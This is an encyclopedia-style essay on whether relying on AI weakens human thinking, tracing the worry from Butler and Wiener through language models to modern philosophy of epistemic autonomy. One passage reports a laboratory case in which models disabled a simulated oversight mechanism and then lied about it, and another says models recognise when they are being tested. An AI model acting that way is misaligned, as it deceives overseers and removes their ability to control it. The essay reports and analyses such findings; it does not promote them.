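# AI and human cognitive autonomy: whether reliance on machines weakens human thinking

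## Two old fears about thinking machines

Artificial intelligence (AI) means computer systems that do work that would otherwise require human thought, such as answering questions, drafting text or planning a task. Two fears about such machines have recurred since the first computers. One is that the machines will escape human control and cause outcomes nobody wanted. The other is that people will leave so much of their thinking to machines that they stop thinking for themselves, or begin to think as the machines do. This second fear concerns cognitive autonomy, which means forming, checking and revising beliefs by one's own judgement, including judgement about whom to trust. People could lose some of this autonomy even if the machines worked exactly as their makers intended.

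The fears that machines will rule people and that people will be too comfortable in their dependence to object are both older than the computer. Both appear in *Darwin Among the Machines*, a letter by the English writer Samuel Butler that a newspaper in Christchurch, New Zealand, printed on 13 June 1863. The letter applied the new theory of evolution to machinery. Butler suggested that human use selects among machines much as nature selects among animals, and that people were giving machines a "self-regulating, self-acting power" that would one day do for them what intellect had done for humanity. Man would eventually be to the machine what the horse and the dog are to man. Butler expected the machines to treat people kindly, because they would need people to feed them, mend them and build their successors, and he thought people would probably live better tame than wild. Yet the letter ends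 with a call to destroy every machine at once. If that was already impossible, Butler added, the servitude had begun and people had accepted it. Butler was a satirist, and it is hard to know how much of this he meant.

### Wiener and the checkers program

Nearly a century later Norbert Wiener, a mathematician at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), restated Butler's prediction as an engineering problem. Wiener had founded cybernetics, the study of control and communication in living things and machines. In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, published in *Science*, Wiener (1960) argued that machines "can and do transcend some of the limitations of their designers", and that this could make them both effective and dangerous. He rejected the common belief that a machine cannot be original because nothing comes out of it that somebody has not put in. People who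 believed this tended to conclude that a machine's makers can always step in and change what it does, and they had laughed at Butler for that reason.

His evidence was a program that played checkers. He did not name its maker in 1960, but Wiener, in *God and Golem, Inc*, a short book with a preface from 1963, credited it to Arthur Samuel of IBM. Nobody can play checkers by calculating every line to the end. Gilbert Burck (1964), in *Will the computer outwit man?*, an article for the business magazine *Fortune*, put the number of possible choices in a game at 10<sup>40</sup>. A program therefore has to estimate. It gives each legal move a score, in the simplest case a weighted sum

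score = w₁f₁ + w₂f₂ + w₃f₃ + …

where each *f* is a factor that good players care about (pieces won or lost, freedom to move, command of the board) and each *w* is the weight that factor carries. The program plays the move with the highest score. If the weights never change, it plays rigidly, and an opponent who finds a trick that beats it can use the trick again. The learning version stopped playing from time to time, went through the record of earlier games, and worked out which weights would have gone best with winning. Then it played on with the new weights, and the old tricks might fail.

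After 10 to 20 hours of this, Wiener reported, such a program played checkers markedly better than the person who had written it. It was weak in the endgame because it kept to one strategy throughout the game, and chess programs had only reached a fair amateur level. But the makers of the learning programs no longer had "completely effective control" over them, and people who had played against the programs found them original in their tactics and in how they came to weigh different factors.

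Samuel rejected this account of his own program. He replied in *Science* that September that a machine "is not a genie" (quoted in Today in Science History's *Arthur L. Samuel Quotes*). It has no will, he argued, and any intentions it seems to show are the programmer's own or follow from them by rules the programmer laid down. He gave Burck the same explanation four years later, saying that the program won because its memory, accuracy and speed let it finish in seconds a detailed, unimaginative analysis that would take a man years. In comments on Wiener's work, Samuel (1981) still complained of "an almost paranoid obsession with the dangers of automation".

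Samuel and Wiener were partly arguing about different things. Samuel was right that his program had no will and followed his rules throughout, but Wiener's argument depends only on people being able to write rules whose results they cannot foresee. A program that beats its author is a clear example, because if Samuel had known in advance which moves his rules would lead to, he could have played them himself.

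Wiener then turned to speed. He granted that people may, in principle, eventually understand any machine they build. But a machine that is faster than its users, even if it is no cleverer, may finish its work long before they understand what it did. Their criticism would then come too late to be useful, like the reaction of a driver who sees a wall only after hitting it. An off switch does not solve this, because people have to know when to use it. Wiener compared the situation to locomotor ataxia, a disorder in which patients may have healthy muscles but cannot stand, because the brain no longer receives signals about where the limbs are.

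He therefore warned that people who start a machine they cannot stop in time had better be sure that "the purpose put into the machine is the purpose which we really desire". Later readers remember the article for this warning. For instance, a machine that learned to fight wars by playing war games might win on points but lose the country if the scoring rules left out what the country cared about. Researchers today would call such a system misaligned, meaning that it in effect pursues something other than what people want of it.

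One of his examples fits the argument badly. The owner of a bottle factory programs it for maximum output and goes bankrupt because he finds out six months too late that he should have stopped. Unlike the driver whose car outruns him, the owner had enough time to notice the problem, but he had left the factory to run and was no longer following what it did.

Wiener then stated the second fear explicitly. He wrote that automation takes from the minds of designer and operator "an effective understanding of many of the stages" by which the machine reaches its conclusions. He made a similar point about slavery. A slaveholder wants a slave to be both intelligent and subservient, but complete intelligence and complete subservience are incompatible. Wiener supposed that many clever Greek slaves in ancient Rome had directed the actions of duller masters, who would still have given the orders without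 doing the thinking behind them.

So Wiener had already connected the two fears in 1960, but he gave them unequal weight. He minded the operator's loss of understanding because an operator who cannot follow the machine cannot foresee trouble and prevent it. He did not ask whether the loss would matter if the machine's purposes were the right ones. The loss he described is also narrow, because an operator who cannot follow a machine's reasoning may still reason as well as ever about everything else.

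### Handing over decisions

In November 1962 *Science* published an answer to Wiener by the electrical engineer David L. Johnson and the psychologist Arthur L. Kobler, both at the University of Washington. History of Information's *The Man-Computer Relationship* reprints the opening and the conclusions. Johnson and Kobler thought growing use of computers was inevitable and necessary, and they wanted to set out the precautions that would prove Wiener's prediction false. They had some reason to hurry, because the president of an association of machine accountants had recently forecast that machines would soon make 80 to 90 per cent of executive decisions in American industry.

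They also offered a psychological explanation of why people would defer to computers. Computers were taking on questions where people felt uneasy because they could not tell how good their own judgement was. People in that position would like a neat, well-structured solution. The computer supplies one, though perhaps to only part of the problem, and adopting it feels closer to being right than relying on oneself. "An aura of respectability surrounds a computer output", they wrote, and this makes it tempting to accept the output without qualification. On this account, the danger depends much more on whether people can judge realistically when to use a computer than on what the computer can do. They wanted realistic human thought to come between any automatic decision system and its effect on human affairs. They ended with Butler's question of whether man might become a parasite on the machines,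 an "affectionate machine tickling aphid", and hoped that people would always be able to answer no.

Two years later Burck surveyed the state of artificial intelligence for *Fortune* and sorted the public's worries into three. The first was mass unemployment, which he dismissed; he expected history to credit the computer with keeping the American economy growing. The second was that computers would become so intelligent, even creative, that most people would sink to a humiliating and inferior place in the world. The third was that the computer's knack for "neat, clean decisions" would beguile people into giving up their capacity, and their duty, to make the important decisions themselves, moral and social ones included. (Burck thought this third fear would become academic if the second came true.)

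Burck supported the third fear with Johnson and Kobler's paper and retold one of its cases. Engineers may plot the route of a new highway by a routine computation of physical factors, which may leave out whether the road will make a place ugly. The machine has worked correctly, but somebody has treated a question about what is worth having as a calculation, and the tidy result makes the omission hard to notice. Johnson and Kobler also believed that people already wanted to escape from responsibility, and that the computer made this easier by seeming to take it on. Burck also quoted the psychologist Ulric Neisser, who argued that the shallowness of a computer's motives does no harm in technical work, where success is simple to define, but matters greatly in social, military or moral decisions, where the standards are as subtle as human thinking itself.

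Burck wrote that the warnings were one-sided and came "from supposition and extrapolation" rather than experience, but that they contained a valid point only fools would ignore. He gave two reasons for confidence: a company that left its judgement to a machine would soon lose out to smarter competitors, and computers force people to state their problems so thoroughly that they can hardly miss the shortcomings of their own programs.

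He was right that Johnson and Kobler had a plausible mechanism but no measurements of it. His reassurances were no better supported. Deferring to a machine puts a firm at a competitive disadvantage only if its rivals reach better answers without the machine, and competition does not protect people who use computers outside a market, as students or voters. His second reassurance depended on how people used computers in 1964, when a programmer had to spell out every step in advance.

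A better-known statement of the second fear is attributed to Sydney J. Harris, an American newspaper columnist who died in 1986. The real danger, in this aphorism, is that "men will begin to think like computers", not that computers will begin to think like men. Today in Science History's *Sydney J. Harris Quotes* traces it only to a 1988 collection by Howard W. Eves, *Return to Mathematical Circles*, which gives no reference. Harris certainly wrote on the theme. In a 1976 selection of his work, he remarks that it is not enough for a few brilliant people to build computers that "think" for everyone else, since the greatest thinking machine is inside each person. The attribution is therefore plausible but unproven. Johnson and Kobler feared that decision-makers would stop judging, whereas the aphorism describes people who still think but do so like machines, a possibility that the computer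 scientist Joseph Weizenbaum explored at length in the 1970s.

### Language models and agents

Marvin Minsky, one of the most optimistic researchers Burck quoted in 1964, thought ten years of work might produce a machine that could hold a reasonable conversation. The public did not get one until 30 November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT.

ChatGPT and its rivals run on large language models. A large language model is a neural network, a mathematical function with billions of adjustable numbers called weights. Developers train it on enormous amounts of text. The model predicts the next fragment of a passage, and a training program compares the prediction with the actual fragment and adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the error. After a vast number of repetitions, the model can plausibly continue almost any text. Further training, on people's ratings of its answers and on problems whose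 solutions a computer can check, turns it into an assistant that answers questions and follows instructions. It writes its reply one fragment at a time, choosing each based on all the text before it.

An AI agent is a language model connected to software that lets it act as well as reply, for example by searching the web, running programs, editing files or sending messages. The model proposes a step, the software carries it out and returns the result, and this repeats until the task is finished or someone stops it. A user may give one instruction and see only the outcome, many steps later.

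Training a language model resembles training Samuel's checkers player, since in both cases a program adjusts weights against a record of results. But Samuel's program weighed factors that people already recognised as good play. Nobody chooses what the individual weights in a language model stand for, and its developers cannot work out its answers from the training procedure they wrote. Burck's second reassurance no longer holds either, because a person can now ask a half-formed question in everyday language and get a finished answer without having stated the problem thoroughly.

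Use of AI assistants has grown very quickly. ChatGPT had 100 million weekly users in November 2023. By the autumn of 2026 it had more than 1.2 billion, and by December it had over 100 million paying customers, counting both individuals and business accounts, according to *OpenAI 称 ChatGPT AI 周活用户超 12 亿，付费用户超过 1 亿* (2026), which IT之家 compiled from OpenAI's disclosures and a Bloomberg report. Google counted a billion monthly users of its Gemini app in August 2026, and Meta had reported more than a billion monthly users for its own assistant the previous autumn. Monthly figures like these are not directly comparable with OpenAI's weekly ones, as TVN24's *Globalny fenomen. Ponad miliard każdego tygodnia* points out. In all of these figures, someone who asked a single question in a week counts as much as someone who consulted the system before every decision.

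Estimates for whole populations are lower and more uneven. Microsoft's *Global AI adoption in 2025* put the share of people worldwide who used generative AI (systems that produce text, images or other content) at roughly one in six in the second half of that year. For early 2026, Microsoft estimated 27.5 per cent in developed regions and 15.4 per cent elsewhere, with the gap widening, according to Digital Watch's *Worldwide AI adoption surges, new report shows*. These estimates cover people aged 15 to 64, and Microsoft scales them up from anonymised activity on its own platforms. Our World in Data's *Estimated share of working-age adults who use generative AI* (2026) notes that coverage is thin in Russia, Iran and parts of China.

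## How a loss of human thinking differs from a fault in machine goals

The number of people who use AI systems does not show what goals the systems pursue or how using them affects people's thinking. These are separate questions, and the two old fears rest on different premises about them.

### The worry about machine goals

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith set out a leading version of the first fear as a chain of claims about what will happen by 2070. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, restates it along these lines:

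1. It will become possible and affordable to build AI systems that are powerful and that act as agents.
2. People will have strong incentives to build them.
3. Aligned systems will be much harder to build than misaligned ones that still look attractive enough to deploy.
4. Some of the misaligned systems will seek power over people, with serious effects.
5. The problem will grow until humanity has lost its power altogether.
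6. Such a loss would be an existential catastrophe, meaning that it would end humanity or permanently ruin its prospects.

Alignment is hard partly because developers can reward only a stand-in for what they care about. One agent was rewarded for keeping down the number of dry tomato plants it could see, and it learned to put a bucket over its head. Another learned to open chests with keys, but in surroundings full of keys it collected them and ignored the chests. Researchers call the first problem reward mis-specification and the second goal misgeneralisation. The claim about power rests on a further idea, instrumental convergence, which holds that power helps with almost any goal, so systems with very different goals would all have a reason to acquire it.

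Thorstad objects that a system won't necessarily pursue power just because power is useful, let alone pursue it until nobody else has any. Money would help most people with most of their goals, yet few would rob a bank even if they could get away with it, because they care about other things too. A system can also be misaligned without being dangerous, for example if it places slightly too much value on people drinking green tea.

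Thorstad also asked GPT-4o, an OpenAI model well behind the best models, whether it would give every living person tumours to cure cancer sooner. It refused and gave sensible moral reasons. This exchange is weak evidence, since a model's answer about an imaginary case may not match what it does when it acts.

*International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes a laboratory case in which models told to reach a goal "at all costs" disabled a simulated oversight mechanism and then made false statements about what they had done. This falls far short of the disempowerment of humanity, so Thorstad's objection to the inference stands. But the case does suggest that a model can describe good conduct without reliably showing it.

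None of the six claims is about how well people think. People could reason as clearly as ever and still lose control to a system with the wrong goals.

### The erosion argument

The second fear also needs setting out, because people who voice it often run several claims together. The erosion argument, as this fear will be called from here on, has four premises:

1. People increasingly adopt machine answers in place of their own reasoning.
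2. Abilities that people do not use weaken, or never form.
3. Those abilities matter even where the machine is better at the task.
4. Neither the tool nor other people make up the loss.

If all four hold, reliance on AI weakens human thinking, and this is a loss even if the AI works well.

User counts cannot establish the premise that people adopt chatbots' answers, since someone may ask a chatbot for objections to a favourite theory and then think harder than before. The premise that unused abilities weaken is a psychological claim, and it covers both losing a skill and never developing one. An accountant who stops doing sums may become slower at them, while a pupil who never does any has no skill to lose and no earlier ability to compare with, which would reveal that something is missing.

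Whether an ability matters is a value judgment, and the answer surely varies between abilities. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) do not count people as disempowered if they can no longer navigate by the stars but have satellite navigation. On their account, losing a skill disempowers people only when the skill is integral to seeing the world accurately, sensing what they value or acting on those values. That makes the premise much more plausible for weighing evidence than for long division.

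Someone who loses an ability may be no worse off if a tool that compensates for the loss is always available. A society can also keep an ability alive in a few people. Most airline passengers, for example, cannot fly a plane. But people still need some ability to choose between tools and between experts, and they cannot delegate all of those choices because they would first have to choose whom to trust.

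### Four cases

Suppose a woman asks an AI system how to invest her savings. In the best case, the system pursues her interests, and she understands its reasoning, questions it and sometimes decides against its advice.

In another case, only the system's goals are different, and in effect it steers her towards funds that pay its maker a commission. She compares the charges, sees the pattern and stops using the system. Her thinking protects her, though it would not if the system could move her money without her consent, or so quickly that she found out too late.

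In the next case, she stops thinking as well. She signs whatever the system drafts, and commissions reduce her savings for years. This is the worst of the four cases, and it connects the two worries, since people who can no longer judge a system's work will struggle to catch its faults.

In the remaining case, the system's goals are right and her savings do well, but she still signs whatever it drafts. If the erosion argument is correct, something other than the system's goals has gone wrong.

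### The faithful adviser

That last case could extend to the rest of her life. From the age of twenty she consults the same adviser about her health, work, friendships and vote. It pursues what she wants, never deceives her, is right 99 times in 100 and explains itself whenever she asks, which she seldom does. By forty she cannot tell whether a loan is expensive, whether a friend has treated her unfairly or whether a politician's argument is any good.

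The adviser has not sought power, and its goals are not misaligned under the definition Thorstad quotes from the philosophers Richard Ngo and Adam Bales, who call goals misaligned if they are undesirable from a human point of view. *Misalignment or misuse?* (2025) sets out the natural thought that an AI whose final goals match human goals will not disempower humanity, because doing so would conflict with those goals. In the adviser's case, that conflict arises only if people want to keep their powers of judgement strongly enough for that to count against their wish for a quick answer.

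It is tempting to say that she needs her own judgement to catch the adviser's mistakes. But consider 1,000 questions, on which the adviser gives 990 right answers and 10 wrong ones. Suppose that she reviews them all, corrects half the wrong answers, and mistakenly overrules one in a hundred of the right ones. She gains 5 correct answers and loses about 10. With an adviser this good, her judgement improves her results only if she very rarely overrules it by mistake. (This counts all errors as equally serious. If the adviser's rare errors are catastrophic and easy to spot, checking pays.)

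A better reason for concern is that she cannot tell a faithful adviser from an unfaithful one. If its maker replaced it with the version that earns commissions, she would carry on as before. Her life goes well because the adviser is faithful, which she cannot check herself, although other people might check it for her.

The adviser may also change what she wants. Mitelut, Smith and Vamplew (2023), in *Intent-aligned AI systems deplete human agency*, argue that alignment research too often treats human intentions as fixed and outside the system's influence. In their simulations, truthful, non-coercive AI systems recommended actions. When the systems could also affect what the simulated people valued, those values changed drastically, even when the systems' influence was ten to a hundred times weaker than other influences. These simulations are very simple and cannot show how large the effect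 would be in real life. Still, after twenty years the adviser may be serving wants that it helped to form, and it is then unclear what being faithful to her would mean.

It is unclear whether she counts as disempowered under the definition that Sharma and colleagues use. They call people situationally disempowered to the extent that their beliefs are inaccurate, their value judgements are not authentically theirs, or their actions do not fit their values. They say this concerns outcomes, not capacities. Her beliefs are mostly true and her actions mostly suit her, so she does well on outcomes, at least if her values are still her own. But she has lost skills whose loss, they say, can disempower people. It seems more accurate to say that she gets good results but has little cognitive autonomy, and to leave open how bad that is.

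### How the two worries compare

| | A fault in machine goals | A loss of human thinking |
|---|---|---|
| Where the fault lies | In what the system pursues | In how people use it, and in whatever encourages that use |
| Who could notice | Developers and outside testers, unless the system hides the fault | Someone who sees the person work without the system |
| Does better alignment cure it? | Yes | Only in part |
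| Can people reverse it? | Yes, by retraining or shutdown, while they still have control | Perhaps, by practice, but not by shutdown alone |

People disagree about who is responsible for a loss of thinking. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey of 272 experts, one expert held the user primarily responsible and so looked for remedies in users' critical thinking. Another pointed to developers' responsibility, because their design choices determine how much autonomy people keep. Both can be right, since a chatbot may make it easy to skip the reasoning, but a student with an essay due in an hour also has their own reasons to skip it.

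Users may find it hard to notice a loss of their own thinking. Sharma and colleagues analysed 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's assistant Claude, looking for exchanges that might disempower users by distorting their beliefs, value judgements or actions. Severe potential for distorted beliefs, the most common severe kind, appeared in fewer than one conversation in a thousand. In a separate set of conversations that users had rated, those with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment received higher approval than average. Some users complained afterwards, for instance that a message the AI had drafted "wasn't me". People who choose to rate conversations may be unusual, and single conversations cannot show whether anyone's abilities fade over months. But the ratings suggest that user satisfaction is a poor way to detect these problems.

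Faults in machine goals can also escape notice. Bengio and colleagues report that models now regularly recognise when they are being tested, which makes their behaviour in tests a less reliable guide to their behaviour in use. And they reserve the term "loss of control" for cases in which regaining control would be extremely costly or impossible. So a fault in machine goals may be easy to correct early and impossible to correct late. A loss of thinking has no such sharp point of no return for one person, though a society might approach one if nobody remained who could teach the missing skill. (Researchers use the name gradual disempowerment for a related process in which whole societies lose influence over their own institutions.)

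### Would better machines make the fear academic?

Burck thought the fear of abdication would be academic if computers came to surpass human brainpower, "broadly defined", because their judgements would then be superior too. The argument has serious defenders today. The pseudonymous writer Bentham's Bulldog (2026) argues in *We Should Hand Off To Morally Reflective AIs* that it is very important to hand most high-stakes decisions to AI systems that reflect on moral philosophy and revise their values as they do so.

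The Cosmos Institute, in *live by the claude die by the claude*, gives four arguments for such deference before rejecting it. The arguments are that people neglect the scale of distant or future harms, have moral intuitions that evolved for small groups, fail to coordinate on problems such as climate change, and often fail to satisfy even their own preferences. If a machine did better on all four counts, insisting on one's own judgement could seem negligent towards everyone affected.

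Burck's inference nevertheless has a gap, because a machine might judge better than people about what is true or what will work and still pursue the wrong ends. Bentham's Bulldog avoids this by adding the condition that the hand-over should come once the systems are "aligned, coherent, and well-tested". But somebody has to judge whether the systems meet that condition, so people still need their own judgement to decide when to hand over.

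Machines have also not overtaken people in everything. They may be far better than people at one kind of judgement and worse at a closely related one, and a person who has stopped judging altogether cannot tell which is which. Vallor, a philosopher at the University of Edinburgh, would deny that even beating people at a vast array of tasks makes a system superhuman. In *The Danger Of Superhuman AI Is Not What You Think*, she argues that calling it superhuman leads people to value themselves only as slow machines for completing tasks. Because this danger lies in how people think of themselves, it would remain even if no machine ever had a bad goal.

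Even if a machine judged better about everything and had the right goals, and people knew both facts, the Cosmos Institute would still object. It holds that people develop partly by choosing, struggling and making mistakes, and that even perfect results "leave us undeveloped" if someone else provides them. A reader who cares only about results has no reason to accept this. Others will accept it only for some decisions. Few people would risk choosing the wrong antibiotic in order to develop, but many would mind never having worked out for themselves what they believe. Burck wrote of people's obligation to make the important decisions as well as their capacity. A better machine does not obviously fulfil that obligation, just as a juror who copies a wiser person's verdict has not done what the court asked.

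So Burck was right only under strong assumptions: the machine's superiority is general, its goals are right, people can know this, and only a decision's outcome matters.

### Is a system that weakens its user misaligned?

One could instead argue that the two worries are not separate. If people would not, on reflection, want to lose their powers of judgement, a system that weakens those powers may be failing to do what they want.

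*Alignment Myopia in Generative AI* (Denton, Davani and colleagues, 2026) makes the most developed case for treating the problem this way. When developers train an assistant on people's ratings, they use a reward model, a program that learns to predict which answers people prefer, and train the assistant towards answers that the program scores highly. People rate an answer soon after they get it, when they can see that it is useful but can't yet see any effect on their skills. Denton and colleagues call the resulting neglect of long-term effects alignment myopia. They think it can contribute to weaker critical thinking, impaired learning and a loss of agency, and they want developers to train for people's long-term well-being as well as for immediate usefulness.

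This is a strong argument, because it makes some of the erosion look like the case of the agent with the bucket on its head. Training rewards a stand-in (approval now) for what people care about (being better off). Consistent with this, Sharma and colleagues found that a model trained to prefer helpful, honest and harmless answers sometimes preferred the answer with more potential to disempower the user.

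But the account does not cover every case. Satellite navigation has no reward model and does not flatter its users, yet it can leave drivers unable to find their way without it. One pupil may use a chatbot as a tutor, while another has the same chatbot do the homework. Denton and colleagues accept much of this, writing that alignment is one of many points of intervention and that current training is not the only cause of the harms they describe.

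Some users know that relying on an AI may weaken their own thinking and still want the answer. An adviser that withheld it for their own good would override a considered wish, and it would be odd to call that adviser better aligned with them. Denton and colleagues raise the problem of paternalism themselves, and note that standards of well-being differ between people and cultures. According to *Full-Stack Alignment* (2025), an assistant that serves expressed wants will reinforce impulses that people later reject, while one that guesses at their "true" values may impose an arbitrary reading on them. The proposed solution is to help users distinguish passing wants from values they would endorse on reflection, but nobody yet knows how to do this reliably.

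Even a developer who accepts the goal would struggle to measure it. Long-term effects take months or years to appear, and they are hard to trace to one feature of a model because many other things influence a user's life. Recommender systems, which choose what people see on social media and similar services, are a discouraging precedent. Their makers moved from counting clicks to measuring long-term value, but Denton and colleagues point out that they mostly measured it by whether users kept coming back. People who can no longer manage without an adviser would also keep coming back, so this measure would count their dependence as value.

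Mitelut and colleagues argue that preserving human agency needs to be a separate and primary objective, though they expect the objection that alignment with human intentions already includes it. They reason that if a system only tries to fulfil people's intentions, the easiest way to do so may be to change them. This disagreement is partly about words. Anyone can define "aligned" so broadly that every lasting harm to users counts as misalignment, but that definition doesn't help determine whether the remedy lies in training, product design or how a school sets homework. It is more useful to say that only some of the erosion of human thinking comes from misaligned training.

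### How official risk lists divide them

Bengio and colleagues wrote their assessment with advice from experts nominated by more than 30 countries and international organisations. They sort the risks of general-purpose AI into malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks. They class loss of control as a malfunction, along with reliability problems, and risks to human autonomy as systemic, along with effects on the labour market. The systemic category fits the faithful adviser because that adviser has not malfunctioned.

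A footnote complicates this division, because it means over-reliance on AI can also count as a loss of control. The footnote distinguishes active loss of control, in which AI systems act to undermine human control, from passive loss of control, in which people come to rely too heavily on AI for decisions and other important functions of society. The section on loss of control covers only the active kind, and the section on autonomy covers part of the passive kind.

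The expert survey groups these risks differently. Its category "loss of human agency and autonomy" includes both people delegating key decisions and AI systems making decisions that reduce human control, and it lists becoming "cognitively enfeebled" as one possible result. One expert suspected that the loss would happen because people would lose track of millions of interacting AI agents. This could happen even to people who reason well.

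"Autonomy" in these lists also means more than thinking. Bengio and colleagues say it requires authentic values, the freedom and ability to act on them, and the competence to understand, plan and regulate oneself. Their chapter covers emotional dependence on chatbots as well as critical thinking. The erosion argument mainly concerns competence. Bengio and colleagues also report that researchers have not agreed on a definition of autonomy in people's interactions with AI, which makes effects on it hard to observe or evaluate.

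## What cognitive autonomy is

Researchers lack an agreed definition partly because several different ideals are called autonomy. Discussions of them often begin with the philosopher Immanuel Kant's short 1784 essay *What is Enlightenment?*, which describes enlightenment as release from "tutelage", the inability to use one's understanding without direction from someone else. Kant thought people bring tutelage on themselves when they have enough reason but lack the courage to use it. He wrote that laziness and cowardice keep a great part of mankind in tutelage for life, and that tutelage is comfortable. He need not think, he wrote, if he has "a book which understands for me", a pastor who has a conscience for him and a physician who decides his diet.

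These examples differ. The book replaces its reader's understanding and the pastor replaces moral judgement, but the physician makes a practical decision about which he probably knows more than the patient. Many people today would object to the pastor and accept the physician. Kant was complaining about people who could judge for themselves but do not, so his complaint does not obviously apply to someone who follows a doctor because she knows no medicine. The phrase "without direction from another" might mean that people must do all the thinking themselves, or only that they must stay in charge of it.

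### Four notions

Someone who praises a person for thinking for herself could mean any of the following:

1. She works things out alone, from her own evidence and by her own reasoning.
2. She governs her own inquiry. She decides which questions to pursue, how far to pursue them and whom to trust, and she can change her mind about all of this.
3. Her beliefs and values are her own, and nobody planted them in her.
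4. She keeps an ability in reserve. She could do the reasoning if she had to, whether or not she usually does.

A person can have one of these without the others. A retired ship's navigator who sails by satellite doesn't calculate the ship's position but could if the signal failed. A member of a cult may reason constantly and alone, but from premises the cult instilled.

In *Why Think for Yourself?*, Matheson (2022) divides governing one's inquiry into choosing which questions to look into and deliberating about them, which means finding and weighing the reasons. Other people can supply those reasons and teach a person how to weigh them. Matheson quotes the philosopher Nathan King, who says autonomy requires thinking "for ourselves, not by ourselves". This rules out mere deference, which is taking on a belief solely because somebody said so.

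### The egoism objection

A strict rule of working everything out alone defeats itself. Anyone who adopted it because Kant recommended it would break it by relying on him. A person who tried to set aside everything she had learned from others would lose the language and arithmetic she reasons with, along with her knowledge of her date of birth, the shape of the continents and nearly all of science.

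Philosophers call the strict view epistemic egoism. In its extreme form, another person's word is never a reason to believe anything. In a weaker form, as philosophers commonly draw it, a person may rely on others once she has established for herself that they are reliable. The weaker form runs into much the same trouble. To check a doctor's record, she has to consult registers, statistics and other doctors, and then check those too. Small children also learn by trusting people long before they can assess anyone, and without that early trust they would never acquire the means to do so.

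Even where thinking alone is possible, it is often the worse method. In one of Matheson's examples, Luna learns from a chemist friend that the formula of caffeine is C<sub>8</sub>H<sub>10</sub>N<sub>4</sub>O<sub>2</sub>. She could try to derive it from measurements of her own, but she would be more likely to bungle the work than to improve on her friend's answer. Insisting on one's own check can also be a fault. If someone's partner says that the dogs have eaten, and he refuses to believe it until he has seen the evidence, he treats his partner as dishonest or incompetent. (This last point does not carry over easily to machines, since a driver who checks a navigation system against a map insults nobody.)

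Some philosophers think the word "autonomy" is the problem. Levy (2023), in *Against Intellectual Autonomy*, argues that good thinking about testimony consists in thinking with others, and proposes the term "intellectual interdependence" instead. In *How We Govern Our Minds Through Others*, published in October 2026, Carter and Levy keep the older word but argue that any autonomy worth valuing requires dependence on other people, tools and technology. Tanesini (2022), in *Scaffolding Knowledge*, goes further, arguing that human knowledge has often grown because people shifted mental effort onto physical and social structures, so that they "succeed more by contributing less" to solving problems. Her claim concerns what people achieve with such structures, and it could be true even if those people become worse at solving problems without them.

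The egoism objection refutes the idea that all reliance is a failure. It does not show that every kind of reliance is equally good, and a useful account has to separate the kinds. Bracker and van Woudenberg (2026), in *Infringements of AI on Epistemic Autonomy*, reject both forms of egoism and offer a graded account instead. They suggest that autonomy in matters of knowledge has four typical features, each of which comes in degrees:

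- figuring things out oneself;
- trusting others with good reason;
- forming beliefs in ways that do not bypass one's cognitive competences;
- believing conscientiously.

Working things out is now one feature among several, so a person who relies heavily on others can still score well on the rest.

They illustrate this with two people called Agnes who use Grammarly, a program that corrects and improves writing. One is nine years old and has minimal autonomy in using it. The other is a professional editor whose autonomy remains high. The software is the same, but the two differ in what they can already do and how well they understand AI. This explanation seems right but incomplete. The child would accept a teacher's corrections just as blindly, and few people would worry about that, because a good teacher corrects her so that she will eventually not need correcting. So it also matters whether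 the child's dependence is a step towards competence.

Bracker and van Woudenberg also describe "autonomy self-deception", in which people keep an illusion of competence as they become dependent. The editor could slide into this if she still believed she was judging suggestions that she had stopped reading closely.

Because the features come in degrees, the account fits real people better than a yes-or-no definition. But the four features vary separately, so they do not add up to one score. A conspiracy theorist may figure out a great deal for himself but rarely trust others for good reasons, while his neighbour figures out little for himself but usually has good reasons for trusting the people he relies on. Which of them is more autonomous depends on which features matter most.

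### Planted beliefs

The third of Bracker and van Woudenberg's features, not bypassing a person's competences, is also central to a stronger claim by the Glasgow philosopher J. Adam Carter. In *Autonomous Knowledge* (2022), he argues that a belief must be autonomous to count as knowledge. The book was prompted by devices such as brain implants, which might one day put information directly into people's minds.

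The argument starts from a thought experiment by the philosopher Keith Lehrer. A surgeon secretly implants a very accurate thermometer in the head of a man called Truetemp. It makes him believe, correctly, that the temperature is 104 degrees. He has no idea why he keeps thinking about the temperature, and he never checks it. Most philosophers who study knowledge deny that he knows it is 104 degrees, even though the process that produced his belief is reliable.

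The usual explanation for why Truetemp lacks knowledge is that he has no good reason for his belief. In *Epistemic Autonomy and Externalism*, Carter (2020) responds by imagining a device that also makes Truetemp believe a good reason for the temperature belief and base that belief on it. If he did not know the temperature before, it is hard to see how a second planted belief could help. Other philosophers say he lacks knowledge because the belief does not come from an ability that is properly connected to the rest of his thinking. So Carter imagines a device that also rewires his mind to create those connections, and Truetemp still seems not to know. Carter concludes that a device could meet any ordinary condition on knowledge for a person, so knowledge must also require that the belief be autonomous.

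What makes a belief autonomous cannot be just the state of a person's mind at the moment, Carter argues. Ann and Beth both believe that Cicero's scribe was called Tiro. Ann read it in a book. Scientists brainwashed Beth until her beliefs about Roman history matched Ann's exactly. Their minds are now identical, but only Ann knows about Tiro, so the difference has to lie in how each of them came to believe it. On Carter's final definition, a belief fails to be autonomous if both of these conditions hold:

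1. The person acquired it in a way that bypassed or pre-empted her cognitive competences.
2. As a result, she cannot easily enough give it up.

The wording deals with particular cases. "Pre-empted" covers a device that surgeons install in an infant, who has no competences yet to bypass. Carter speaks of competences because using one's mind is not enough. Truetemp might choose his future beliefs while drunk, or while sober in a room with no information, by tossing a coin. He would be using his faculties, but not in conditions where they work properly. "Easily enough" prevents a belief from counting as autonomous just because a bolt of lightning might dislodge it.

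Consent makes no difference on this account. Someone who willingly takes hallucinogens and then crashes a car is responsible for the crash, but Truetemp would not know the temperature just because he had paid for the operation. Carter allows that it might help if Truetemp also learned how the device works. The analogy with chatbots is imperfect, but agreeing to use a source is clearly different from having grounds to trust it.

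Carter's definition is easy to meet. Someone who reads a chatbot's answer and accepts it has understood what it says, and can usually drop the belief when she meets good evidence against it. So her belief is autonomous in Carter's sense, even if she accepted it without thinking it over. The definition distinguishes knowledge from brainwashing, but most of the erosion argument is about lazy thinking, which the definition was not meant to rule out.

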